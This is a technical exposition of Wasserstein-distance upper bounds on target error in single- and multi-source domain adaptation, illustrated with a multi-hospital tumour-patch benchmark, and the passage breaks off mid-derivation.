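# Wasserstein-distance bounds on target error in multi-source adversarial domain adaptation

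## What does it mean to learn from several source populations and be tested on another?

Domain adaptation is the area of machine learning concerned with training a model on one population and using it on another. In the multi-source form, the labelled training data come from several populations, while the target population provides only unlabelled inputs. Learning theory gives upper bounds on the model's error on the target population. Many of these bounds use the Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, to measure how far apart the populations are.

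A tumour detector is a good running example. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets for testing models outside their training populations, one of them made of tissue slides from five hospitals. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of lymph-node tissue from a breast cancer patient. The label is 1 if pathologists marked any pixel in the central 32-by-32 square as tumour, and 0 otherwise. Three hospitals supply the labelled training patches, 302,436 of them from ten slides per hospital, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Another hospital supplies 85,054 labelled patches used only for scoring. Working hospitals also accumulate slides that nobody has labelled. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital and about 1.8 million from the training hospitals.

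Models do worse at the new hospital. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on the labelled patches alone, it reached 85.8% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.8% at the test hospital. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised these accuracies to 90.6% and 82.0%. (The held-out patches come from the same thirty slides as the training patches, so part of the gap may reflect new slides rather than a new hospital.) Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* and got about 97% at the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals not used in training.

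The formal vocabulary is short. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, define a domain as a pair: a distribution μ over inputs, and a labelling function, here written r, that gives each input its correct label, or the probability of label 1 where the input does not settle the matter. The three training hospitals are source domains and the test hospital is the target domain. A hypothesis h is a candidate predictor, a function that turns a patch into a number between 0 and 1. Its target error is its average distance from the truth,

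ε_T(h) = E_T |h(x) − r_T(x)|,

where E_T means the average over target inputs. The source error ε_S(h) has the same form with the source's distribution and labelling function. If the network outputs 0.8 for a patch that certainly contains tumour, the loss on that patch is 0.2. If h only ever outputs 0 or 1 and the labels are certain, the error is simply the share of wrong answers, so 70.8% accuracy is a target error of 0.292.

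Three sources give three source errors, which we combine into a weighted average using source weights α, non-negative numbers that sum to one. Pooling all the patches weights each hospital by its number of patches, but other weights are possible. In *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport*, Turrisi, Flamary and colleagues (2020) learn the weights along with the classifier, so that sources close to the target count for more.

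The learner has labelled samples from each source and an unlabelled sample from the target. Strictly, it also has no target labels for tuning or for deciding when to stop training. The hospital benchmark is slightly less strict, since the fifth hospital supplies labelled patches for tuning. Vadlamani and colleagues didn't use those patches. They chose their network by its performance at the training hospitals, and they give this as one reason it scored 67.3% when the original benchmark reported 70.3%.

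### How hospitals can differ

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), factors as either P(x)·P(y|x) or P(y)·P(x|y). The usual kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution, P(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, laboratories stain tissue differently, which changes how a tumour looks but not whether it is a tumour. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in such data. Differences in scanners and acquisition protocols have the same effect in radiology, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) adds changes in patient populations over time, as when a new disease appears in a pandemic.

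Label shift is a change in the class proportions, P(y), while the appearance of each class stays the same. Suppose some texture is nine times as common in tumour patches as in normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, a patch with that texture has a 90% chance of being tumour. If one in ten does, the chance is 50%. The best answer for the same image changes even though the staining and labelling have not, because r(x) depends on the class proportions wherever the classes overlap. The benchmark avoids this problem because its labelled hospital sets were built with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, but the problem can arise in a real hospital, where the proportions are not controlled.

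The labelling rule can also change. If the fourth hospital's pathologists counted tumour anywhere in the patch, not just in the central square, some identical images would be labelled 0 at the source and 1 at the target. In *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018) rule this out by assuming one labelling function for both domains. Redko and colleagues allow each domain to have its own.

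Terms for these shifts vary. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use four categories, dividing changes in the relation between inputs and labels into conditional and concept shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort shifts by their cause. To judge which factor is likely to stay the same, they propose asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would change an outline that a radiologist draws on a scan, so the image causes the label, and a stable P(y|x) is at least plausible as long as the annotators keep their habits. It would not change a laboratory result, because there the disease causes the image, and a stable P(x|y) is the more natural assumption.

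Real cases mix several kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model that is trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used in a clinic with weaker scanners and a different age range. The image quality changes, brains of another age look different, and the mix of tumour types changes too. It is also hard to tell afterwards which kind of shift has occurred. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics and a change in disease frequency can affect a model's outputs in similar ways but need different remedies, because recalibrating the outputs can handle a change in frequency only if nothing else has changed. A changed labelling rule might not show up in unlabelled data at all, since two hospitals with identical images and opposite labels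 would provide the same unlabelled target sample.

### Two definitions of the Wasserstein distance

What unlabelled data can show is how far the target inputs lie from the source inputs. Redko and colleagues introduce the Wasserstein distance with the classic picture of mines and factories. Treat the source distribution as ore lying at mines and the target distribution as demand at factories. A coupling γ is a transport plan: a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) that gives the amount of ore going from mine x to factory y. Its totals by mine must match μ_S and its totals by factory must match μ_T. With ρ(x, y) for the distance between two points, the cost of a plan is the average distance the ore travels, and W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

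W1(μ_S, μ_T) = inf over couplings γ of E_γ[ρ(x, y)].

The other definition has no transport in it. It needs the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the smallest K such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·ρ(x, y) for every pair of points, or in plain terms the steepest slope the function ever has. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that

W1(μ_S, μ_T) = sup over f with K ≤ 1 of E_T[f] − E_S[f].

Here we look for the function f of limited slope whose average differs most between the two domains. The order of subtraction does not matter, because −f satisfies the same slope limit as f.

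Half of the agreement between the two has a short proof. Let γ be any coupling and f any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. E_T[f] − E_S[f] equals the average of f(y) − f(x) over the pairs in γ, because x is distributed as S and y as T. Since f(y) − f(x) is never more than ρ(x, y), the gap for every such f is at most the average of ρ(x, y) under every coupling. Redko and colleagues use the same step, in a more abstract space, to bring W1 into their bound.

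The other half, that the best function closes the gap, is harder to prove, but thinking of the function as a price makes it plausible. Let f(x) be the price of ore at location x. A haulier buys at the mines, sells at the factories and earns E_T[f] − E_S[f]. Since prices at two places never differ by more than the distance between them, the earnings cannot exceed the cost of the haul. When the distributions consist of finitely many points, finding the cheapest plan is a linear programme, and linear programming theory guarantees that some set of prices makes earnings equal cost. At those prices, the cheapest plan moves ore only along routes where the price difference equals the distance.

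A small example on the number line shows both definitions at work. The source has mass 1/2 at 0 and 1/2 at 1. The target has mass 1/2 at 0.2 and 1/2 at 1.2. Every coupling depends on a single number t between 0 and 1/2, the mass that goes from 0 to 0.2. The rest of the mass at 0 must go to 1.2, an equal amount must come back from 1 to 0.2, and mass t goes from 1 to 1.2. The cost is

0.2t + 1.2(1/2 − t) + 0.8(1/2 − t) + 0.2t = 1 − 1.6t.

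Crossing everything over (t = 0) moves the points an average distance of 1, and pairing them at random (t = 1/4) moves them 0.6. Moving each point to its near neighbour (t = 1/2) gives 0.2, the minimum over all plans. In the dual problem, f(x) = x has slope 1, a source average of 0.5 and a target average of 0.7, so its gap is also 0.2. Because the plan and the function both give 0.2, neither can be improved, and W1 = 0.2.

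Total variation, an older way to compare distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set. The set {0, 1} has probability 1 under the source and 0 under the target, so total variation is 1, its maximum. It would still be 1 if the target points were 0.001 or 100 units from the source points, whereas W1 would be 0.001 in the first case and 100 in the second. Turrisi and colleagues prove that target error is at most the weighted source error plus the largest possible loss times the total variation between the domains' joint distributions of inputs and labels. When the inputs do not overlap, as here, that bound is the weighted source error plus the largest possible loss, which makes it vacuous.

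W1 avoids this by limiting the slope, but the resulting bound depends on that limit. If a function has Lipschitz constant K, its averages on the two domains can differ by as much as K times W1. Consider a loss that is 0 at 0, rises to 1 at 0.2, falls back to 0 at 1 and rises to 1 again at 1.2. Its steepest slope is 5. Its source average is 0 and its target average is 1, a difference of 5 × 0.2. A predictor with that loss is perfect on the source and always wrong on the target, even though the Wasserstein distance is only 0.2. A small W1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing K. W1 also depends on the units, since multiplying every coordinate by ten makes W1 ten times larger and K ten times smaller, leaving only their product unchanged.

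Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor way to compare images, because shifting a patch sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values without changing anything of medical interest. We therefore compare the domains using feature vectors, which are shorter lists of numbers computed from the inputs by the part of a neural network called the feature extractor. Further layers turn the same vector into the prediction.

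A domain discriminator is another network, trained on feature vectors to tell the domains apart. It can be a domain classifier, which outputs the probability of each domain, or a critic like that of Shen and colleagues, which has a limited slope and so approximates the best f in the dual definition. In adversarial training, the feature extractor learns to shrink the difference that the discriminator detects.

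### What a bound on target error guarantees

A test score estimates a model's error at the target hospital by counting its mistakes on a labeled sample, so it is close to the true error, give or take sampling noise. An upper bound is a limit on that error that follows from assumptions. The Wasserstein bound is the source error plus a multiple of W1 and a term λ for how far the labels can disagree. If the assumptions hold and the bound is 0.35, the target error could be 0.34 or 0.02. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, because no error can exceed 1. A model with a lower bound than another is not necessarily the better model.

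A bound is attractive because most of it can be computed without target labels, which are unavailable in deployment. Castro and colleagues point out that performance after deployment is difficult or impossible to assess without them, and that a laboratory test score may not carry over to the clinic. Scores that rank models without target labels have not solved this problem. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models on eleven medical adaptation tasks and tried 13 such scores. The models these scores selected fell an average of 6.4 percentage points short of the best available, even when target labels were used to pick the most favourable score for each task. A bound does have a proof, but the proof holds only under its assumptions, and λ depends on the target labels that the learner does not have.

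## How does the distance between one source and the target limit the target error?

The three-term bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their hypotheses output only 0 or 1. The first distance they tried was total variation (TV below), which gave

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2·TV + D,

where D is the average gap between the two labelling functions, over whichever domain makes it smaller. They had two complaints about TV. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions, and it is stricter than it needs to be. It picks out the worst set of inputs among all possible sets, while a hypothesis from a limited class can only make its mistakes on some of them.

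They therefore restricted the search. For a class H of hypotheses, the H-divergence is

d_H = 2 · sup over h in H of |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|.

The divergence d_H is never larger than 2·TV, and a classifier can estimate it. If every source input is labeled 0 and every target input 1, and the hypothesis in H that best separates them has error rate e, averaged over the two domains, then d_H = 2(1 − 2e), provided H also contains the reverse of each of its hypotheses. Guessing gives d_H = 0, an error rate of 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. Finding the best hypothesis is computationally intractable for most classes, so Ben-David and colleagues used ordinary trained classifiers instead. A classifier that separates the domains less well than the best hypothesis underestimates the distance between them.

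A bound on target error needs slightly more, because it depends on where two hypotheses disagree. HΔH is the class of functions that equal 1 wherever some pair of hypotheses from H give different answers, and 0 elsewhere. Using the divergence for that class, the main bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH + λ,

plus an allowance for finite samples. Here λ is the joint error, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single hypothesis in H achieves. The hypothesis that achieves it is called h*. Finding h* would take target labels, so it appears in the proofs but not in the training.

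In the earlier example on the number line, the source points are at 0 and 1 and the target points are at 0.2 and 1.2. Let H be the threshold classifiers, which output 1 for every x above some cut-off. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, and the probabilities that the two domains assign to any interval differ by at most 1/2. The distance term is therefore 1/2, whereas TV is 1. But the distance term would still be 1/2 if the target points were only 0.001 from the source points, because a threshold can fall between two points however close they are.

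### The proof

Shen and colleagues kept the argument behind this bound and changed only the distance. It starts by comparing h with h* on the target. At every input, |h − r_T| ≤ |h − h*| + |h* − r_T|, so

ε_T(h) ≤ E_T|h − h*| + ε_T(h*).

Next, replace the target average of |h − h*| with its source average, and write G for the difference, E_T|h − h*| − E_S|h − h*|:

ε_T(h) ≤ E_S|h − h*| + G + ε_T(h*).

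On the source, |h − h*| ≤ |h − r_S| + |r_S − h*|, so E_S|h − h*| is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The two errors of h* add up to λ, which leaves

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + λ + G.

G is the only term that compares the two input distributions, and the bounds differ in how they limit G. When hypotheses output 0 or 1, |h − h*| is one of the functions in HΔH, so G ≤ ½·d_HΔH.

Shen and colleagues use slope instead. Suppose every hypothesis in H, including h*, outputs a number between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant at most K. Write g(x) = |h(x) − h*(x)|. For any two inputs x and y, the triangle inequality gives

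g(x) ≤ |h(x) − h(y)| + |h(y) − h*(y)| + |h*(y) − h*(x)| ≤ K·ρ(x, y) + g(y) + K·ρ(x, y).

So g(x) − g(y) is at most 2K·ρ(x, y). The same holds with x and y exchanged, which means that g has Lipschitz constant at most 2K. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the averages of such a function on the two domains differ by at most 2K·W1. Hence G ≤ 2K·W1, and

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K·W1(μ_S, μ_T) + λ.

Shen and colleagues assume that both domains share one labelling function, but their proof never uses this assumption. The source step involves only r_S and the target step only r_T, so the theorem also holds when the labelling rules differ, and λ includes any disagreement between them. The true labels need not vary smoothly either. They may jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring inputs, so duality might not apply to |h − r_T|, and the proof applies it to |h − h*| instead.

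*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) extends the result to more than two classes and to other losses that obey the triangle inequality. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) instead bounds how much worse a learned hypothesis does on the target than the best one in its hypothesis class, and this bound includes neither the source error nor λ.

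The factor of 2 cannot be reduced without further assumptions, because the slopes of h and h* add in the worst case. In one such case, all the source mass is at 0, all the target mass is at 0.2, the probability of label 1 is 1/2 − x in both domains, and h(x) = 1/2 + x. Both functions have slopes of magnitude 1, and they agree at 0, so the source error is 0. The labelling function is in the hypothesis class, so λ is also 0. At 0.2, h outputs 0.7 but the true probability is 0.3, so the target error is 0.4. This equals 2K·W1, since K = 1 and W1 = 0.2.

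### What K does to the guarantee

Suppose the source error is 0.05, W1 is 0.2 and λ is 0.02. With K = 1 the bound is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.47. With K = 5 it is 0.05 + 2.00 + 0.02 = 2.07. The bound is vacuous once it reaches 1, which happens when K is about 2.3. It reaches 0.5 when K is about 1.1, and a network that outputs 1/2 for every patch has an error of 0.5 on 0/1 labels.

All of these numbers are absolute errors, which are not the same as rates of wrong answers. To turn outputs into answers, call a patch tumour if h(x) is at least 1/2. A wrong answer then means that the output is at least 1/2 away from the label, so each mistake contributes at least 1/2 to the loss, and the misclassification rate is at most twice the absolute error. A bound of 0.47 guarantees only that no more than 94% of answers are wrong. To certify a rate below 50%, the bound must be below 0.25, which in this example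 needs K below 0.45. (This conversion requires labels that are certain. If an image leaves the label at even odds, h(x) = 1/2 has zero loss there but still gives the wrong answer half the time.)

The factor of two is larger than necessary for a confident model. Suppose every output on the target is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which we can check without labels. Each mistake then has an error of at least 0.9, so the misclassification rate is at most 0.47/0.9, or about 52%. However, confident outputs tend to need a steep hypothesis.

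Suppose the feature vectors of a normal patch and a tumour patch lie a distance s apart. A hypothesis that fits both exactly goes from 0 to 1 over that distance, so K ≥ 1/s. If it outputs 0.1 and 0.9 instead, then K ≥ 0.8/s. The value K = 5 above is therefore reasonable, since fitting even one pair of oppositely labelled patches 0.2 apart exactly requires K to be at least 5. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the same relation in terms of margins. If a classifier's prediction never changes within any ball of radius γ that contains data, its Lipschitz constant on the data is 1/(2γ).

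With exact fitting, the distance term is at least 2·W1/s, so it is below 1 only if W1, the average distance between the domains, is less than half of s, the distance between the closest pair of points with opposite labels. This condition is strict because W1 is an average over all the data, while s depends on a single pair. A learner can get a smaller K by not fitting the closest pairs, but this raises the source error. Since h* must obey the same slope limit, λ may rise as well. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off in a related bound, where reducing the error terms requires a richer class of hypotheses and so a larger Lipschitz constant.

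Shen and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that linear layers and common activation functions are Lipschitz, and that weight regularisation keeps K from growing too large. The first point shows only that K is finite. The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a distance have a combined constant of up to 1,024. When we measure W1 between feature vectors, as in adversarial training, K is the constant of the layers after the feature extractor. There are usually few of these, which helps keep K small, but measuring W1 there also creates a loophole.

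A feature extractor can reduce W1 during training just by rescaling the features, which leaves K·W1 unchanged. If it divides every feature vector by 100, W1 falls from 0.2 to 0.002, which looks like a large improvement on a training curve. But the later layers must become 100 times as steep to give the same predictions, so K rises from 5 to 500 and the distance term is still 2.

A firm cap on K would close the loophole, because shrinking the features would then make the source labels harder to fit and raise the source error. Shen and colleagues' training objective has no such cap. Its gradient penalty limits the slope of the critic, which estimates W1, but not the slope of the classifier, which is what K bounds in the theorem. Ordinary weight regularisation discourages a steep classifier but does not rule one out.

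### The earlier kernel version

Redko and colleagues had already proved a Wasserstein bound with no K in it:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + W1(μ_S, μ_T) + λ.

The constant is still there, but their assumptions set it to 1. They use a kernel, a similarity function k(x, y) equal to the inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, where φ maps each input to a vector that may have infinitely many coordinates. The kernel comes with a space of functions, those of the form f(x) = ⟨φ(x), f⟩, and the norm ‖f‖ measures how large such a function is. Redko and colleagues take the distance between two inputs to be ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖. They then assume that the loss between any two hypotheses, ℓ(x) = |h(x) − h′(x)|^q for some q > 0, lies in a function space of this kind with norm at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

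|ℓ(x) − ℓ(y)| = |⟨φ(x) − φ(y), ℓ⟩| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖,

so the loss has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in this distance. If its norm were as large as M, the distance term would be M·W1.

To bound G, they first move the averages inside the inner product and then apply Cauchy–Schwarz again:

E_T[ℓ] − E_S[ℓ] = ⟨E_T[φ] − E_S[φ], ℓ⟩ ≤ ‖E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]‖.

The right-hand side is the distance between the average feature vectors of the two domains, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). At this point G already has a limit, but the proof goes on. For any transport plan γ, the difference between the two averages is the average of φ(y) − φ(x) over the pairs in the plan, and the length of an average is at most the average length:

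‖E_T[φ] − E_S[φ]‖ ≤ E_γ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖.

Minimizing the right-hand side over all transport plans gives W1, so MMD ≤ W1. Stopping the proof at MMD would therefore have given a bound at least as tight from the same assumptions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* includes that MMD bound, with a similar proof, right after the Wasserstein one.

The last step can loosen the bound considerably. For example, with the simplest kernel, φ(x) = x, if half the source is at −1, half is at 1 and all of the target is at 0, the averages coincide and MMD is 0. But every unit of mass has to travel a distance of 1, so W1 is 1. With a richer kernel, MMD would reflect the difference in spread, but it would still be no larger than the corresponding W1.

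The kernel assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. The step through h* needs a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out squared error because the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, while two steps of 1/2 cost 1/4 each. In general, q must be at most 1. But then the loss may fall outside the function space. With the linear kernel, h − h′ could be the function x, and |x| is not linear. Some kernels do allow absolute values, so the theorem can still apply, but a user would have to check. Redko and colleagues also define hypotheses as outputting exactly 0 or 1, but the functions in the space of a continuous kernel are continuous, so they cannot jump between the two values. The version by Shen and colleagues avoids these problems because it requires only a limit on slope.

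### Are Wasserstein bounds tighter?

Redko and colleagues argue that Wasserstein bounds are tighter than those based on TV or on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Their argument rests on a chain of inequalities whose correct form is

W1 ≤ diameter × TV ≤ diameter × √(KL/2),

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the input space. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, prove the left-hand inequality with a coupling. TV is the smallest fraction of the mass that any transport plan has to move at all. Leave everything else where it is, and the fraction that moves travels at most the diameter. The right-hand inequality follows from 2·TV² ≤ KL, which they also list.

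Redko and colleagues print the diameter inside the square root, as √(2 × diameter × KL). This cannot be an upper bound on W1 in general, because doubling all distances doubles W1 but multiplies the expression by only √2. For example, if two points are 100 apart and have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 in one domain and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, W1 is 10 and KL is about 0.0204. The printed formula gives about 2.0, which is less than W1, and the corrected formula, diameter × √(KL/2), gives about 10.1.

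Even the corrected chain does not show which bound is tighter, because the distance term in the Wasserstein bound is 2K·W1, which the chain limits only to 2K × diameter × TV. In a TV bound, the distance term can be TV alone. The function |h − h*| lies between 0 and 1, and the averages of such a function on two domains differ by at most TV, so G ≤ TV. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, likewise restates the first bound of Ben-David and colleagues with TV in place of 2·TV. The chain therefore shows that the Wasserstein term is the smaller one only if 2K × diameter is at most 1. Since K × diameter is the most that a hypothesis's output can vary over the whole space, this condition limits the variation to 1/2, which excludes every hypothesis that fits both a tumour patch and a normal patch exactly.

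Either the Wasserstein term or the TV term can be smaller. In the number-line example, TV is 1 and 2K·W1 is 0.4K, so the Wasserstein term is smaller when K is below 2.5. Now suppose the whole source is at 0, while the target has 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 1. Both W1 and TV are 0.01, so with K = 5 the Wasserstein term is 0.1, ten times the TV term. Since both limits on G are valid, we can always use the smaller one.

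TV, MMD and W1 are all integral probability metrics, a general definition used by Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2012) in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two domains, over all functions in a given family. TV, MMD and W1 use different families. For the metric to limit G, its family must contain |h − h*|, and any other functions in the family can only loosen the bound. The table gives the distance terms for the number-line example and for a copy of it in which the target points are 0.001 from the source points.

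| Distance term | Family of functions | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | any function with values between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½·d_HΔH, threshold classifiers | 1 on an interval, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2K·W1 with K = 1 | slope at most 2 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| 2K·W1 with K = 5 | slope at most 10 | 2 | 0.01 |

The rows do not all cover the same hypotheses. A threshold classifier jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant K over the whole line, and the theorem of Shen and colleagues does not apply to it. The values in the Wasserstein rows are small after a tiny shift because those rows exclude hypotheses that change quickly enough for such a shift to change their error substantially.

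On a finite set of points, W1's whole advantage over TV comes from that exclusion. Gibbs and Su prove that W1 is at least d_min × TV on such a set, where d_min is the distance between the two closest points. A class flexible enough to give those two points opposite labels needs K ≥ 1/d_min, and at that slope 2K·W1 is at least 2·TV. They also show that no such inequality holds on infinite sets, where W1 can shrink to 0 while TV stays at 1. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes a partial exception, which is that W1 does limit the TV between two distributions after both are blurred with smooth enough noise. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that TV is itself a Wasserstein distance, for the metric in which any two different points are 1 apart. So W1 improves on TV only if nearness in feature space carries some information about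 the labels.

The discrepancy distance, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced in 2009, fits the requirement more closely than any of these. It is the largest value of |ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)| over pairs of hypotheses in H, where ε(h, h′) is the average loss between the two. The family of functions that defines it therefore contains exactly those the proof might need to handle. For 0/1 hypotheses, the distance equals ½·d_HΔH. Redko and colleagues compare it with W1 without restricting the hypothesis class, and find only an inequality that they call not very informative. If the class is K-Lipschitz, the argument of Shen and colleagues works for every pair h and h′, so the discrepancy is at most 2K·W1. A discrepancy bound is therefore never looser than the Wasserstein bound with the same class and the same λ.

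De Mathelin and colleagues consider only hypotheses that fit the labelled data. Suppose that both domains share a labelling function from the class and that h fits every labelled point exactly. With absolute loss, and apart from sample-size terms, the target error is then at most 2K times the average distance from a target point to its nearest labelled point. This is never more than 2K·W1, because a transport plan must move all of the source mass, including mass at points that are not nearest to any target point. If half the source is at 0, half is at 10 and the whole target is at 0, W1 is 5, but the nearest-point distance is 0 because every target point coincides with a labelled one. The bound requires an exact fit, which noisy labels would make hard to achieve.

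Redko and colleagues make a stronger case for W1 on computational grounds. Computing the discrepancy requires a search over pairs of hypotheses, and the H-divergence requires solving an intractable classification problem. W1 between two samples can be computed with a linear programme, and the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm quickly solves a smoothed version of it for any choice of distance. MMD takes even less computation, since an unbiased estimate of its square can be found in linear time, but its bound covers only losses in the kernel's function space. For a neural network with a limited slope, 2K·W1 is a looser substitute for the discrepancy, but computing it requires a search over single functions rather than pairs of networks.

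## How should several sources be combined in the bound?

With several sources, the single-source bound holds for each of them separately. Write ε_j, μ_j and λ_j for the source error, input distribution and joint error of source j, and call its bound

b_j = ε_j(h) + 2K·W1(μ_j, μ_T) + λ_j.

Suppose three training hospitals have these values for some hypothesis:

| Hospital | Source error | 2K·W1 | λ | b |
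|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The target error is below all three totals, so it is at most 0.16, the smallest of them. Including hospitals B and C can still help, even though their totals are larger. Source errors are measured on finite samples, so more examples make the measurement steadier. Several sources together can also resemble the target more closely than any one of them does.

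### Taking the worst source

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning*, proved a bound for a network they call MDAN, which learns features that look alike across all the domains:

ε_T(h) ≤ max_j ε_j(h) + ½·max_j d_HΔH(μ_j, μ_T) + λ_max.

Here λ_max is the smallest value, over hypotheses, of the target error plus the largest source error. The Wasserstein analogue takes one more line. Let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ_max. The proof for a single source gives, for every j,

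ε_T(h) ≤ ε_j(h) + 2K·W1(μ_j, μ_T) + ε_T(h*) + ε_j(h*),

and replacing each source's terms with the largest over all sources gives

ε_T(h) ≤ max_j ε_j(h) + 2K·max_j W1(μ_j, μ_T) + λ_max.

The two maxima can come from different sources. In the table, B has the largest error and C the largest distance, so the bound is at least 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.72, which is looser than the bound from any single hospital. The later paper, *Adversarial Multiple Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, keeps each source's terms together and takes the largest total. Here that is 0.67, the loosest of the three single-hospital bounds. Zhao and colleagues call this version "quite pessimistic".

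Zhao and colleagues conclude from their theorem that adding sources is not always beneficial. For a fixed hypothesis, the theorem implies the stronger result that an extra source never lowers the bound, because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The allowance for finite samples also grows slightly with the number of sources. An extra source can still help by changing which hypothesis the training produces. Taking the maximum is attractive because it doesn't require choosing weights or knowing in advance which sources resemble the target. As a training objective, it also pushes the network to fit every source and bring each one close to the target.

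### Averaging the bounds

If we multiply each single-source bound by its weight α_j and add them up, we get the weighted-sum form:

ε_T(h) ≤ Σ α_j·[ε_j(h) + 2K·W1(μ_j, μ_T) + λ_j].

With equal weights the three hospitals give 0.37. Whatever the weights, the result lies between the smallest b_j and the largest.

Redko and colleagues state a version for the hypothesis that training actually produces. Write ε_α(h) for the weighted source error Σ α_j·ε_j(h), and D for the weighted sum of the distance and joint-error terms. Since the single-source argument also works with source and target exchanged, ε_α(h) and ε_T(h) differ by at most D for every h. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error on the training samples, ε̂_α, and let h_T be the one with the lowest target error. If the measured weighted error is always within s of the true one, then

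ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_α(ĥ) + D
≤ ε̂_α(ĥ) + s + D
≤ ε̂_α(h_T) + s + D
≤ ε_α(h_T) + 2s + D
≤ ε_T(h_T) + 2s + 2D.

The third line holds because ĥ has the lowest measured error of all hypotheses, including h_T. The theorem has W1 where D has 2K·W1 because of the kernel assumptions described earlier.

Unlike the bound above, this result limits how much worse the trained hypothesis is than the best one available for the target. Both the distance and the joint error are doubled in it. For the three hospitals with equal weights, the doubled distance, 2D, is about 0.61. The result does not give a number for the target error itself, because ε_T(h_T) depends on target labels.

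### Pooling the sources first

Instead of measuring three distances, we can mix the sources into one distribution, μ_α = Σ α_j·μ_j, and measure a single distance from the mixture to the target. The single-source proof goes through unchanged if source averages are replaced with weighted averages over the sources:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_α(h) + 2K·W1(μ_α, μ_T) + λ_α,

where λ_α is the smallest value of ε_T(h) + ε_α(h) that any single hypothesis achieves. As in the single-source case, the labelling functions may differ.

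The mixture's distance to the target is at most the weighted sum of the separate distances. Let γ_j be an optimal transport plan from source j to the target. Applying each γ_j to a fraction α_j of the mass gives a plan from the mixture to the target, because every γ_j ends at the target. The average distance moved under this plan is Σ α_j·W1(μ_j, μ_T), and an optimal plan for the mixture cannot have a larger average.

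The mixture's distance to the target can be zero even when the weighted sum of the separate distances is not. Suppose one source sits entirely at the point 0, another entirely at 2, and the target has half its mass at each. For example, two hospitals might use different stains while the target hospital sends its slides to two laboratories, one with each stain. Each source has to move half its mass a distance of 2 to match the target, so each separate distance is 1, and so is their weighted sum, whatever the weights. The equal-weight mixture, however, is identical to the target, so its distance is 0. In the dual definition, f(x) = x gives the distance for the source at 0, and f(x) = −x gives it for the source at 2. The weighted sum allows a different function for each source, but the mixture distance uses one function for both, so the two sources' differences from the target cancel.

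Now suppose the correct label in every domain is 0 at the point 0 and 1 at the point 2. With K = 1/2, the hypothesis h(x) = x/2 fits every label exactly, so all the source and joint errors are 0. The mixture bound is then 0, which equals the true target error, while the weighted-sum bound is 2K·1 = 1, which is vacuous.

The price of the mixture is a larger joint error. For any hypothesis h,

ε_T(h) + Σ α_j·ε_j(h) = Σ α_j·[ε_T(h) + ε_j(h)] ≥ Σ α_j·λ_j,

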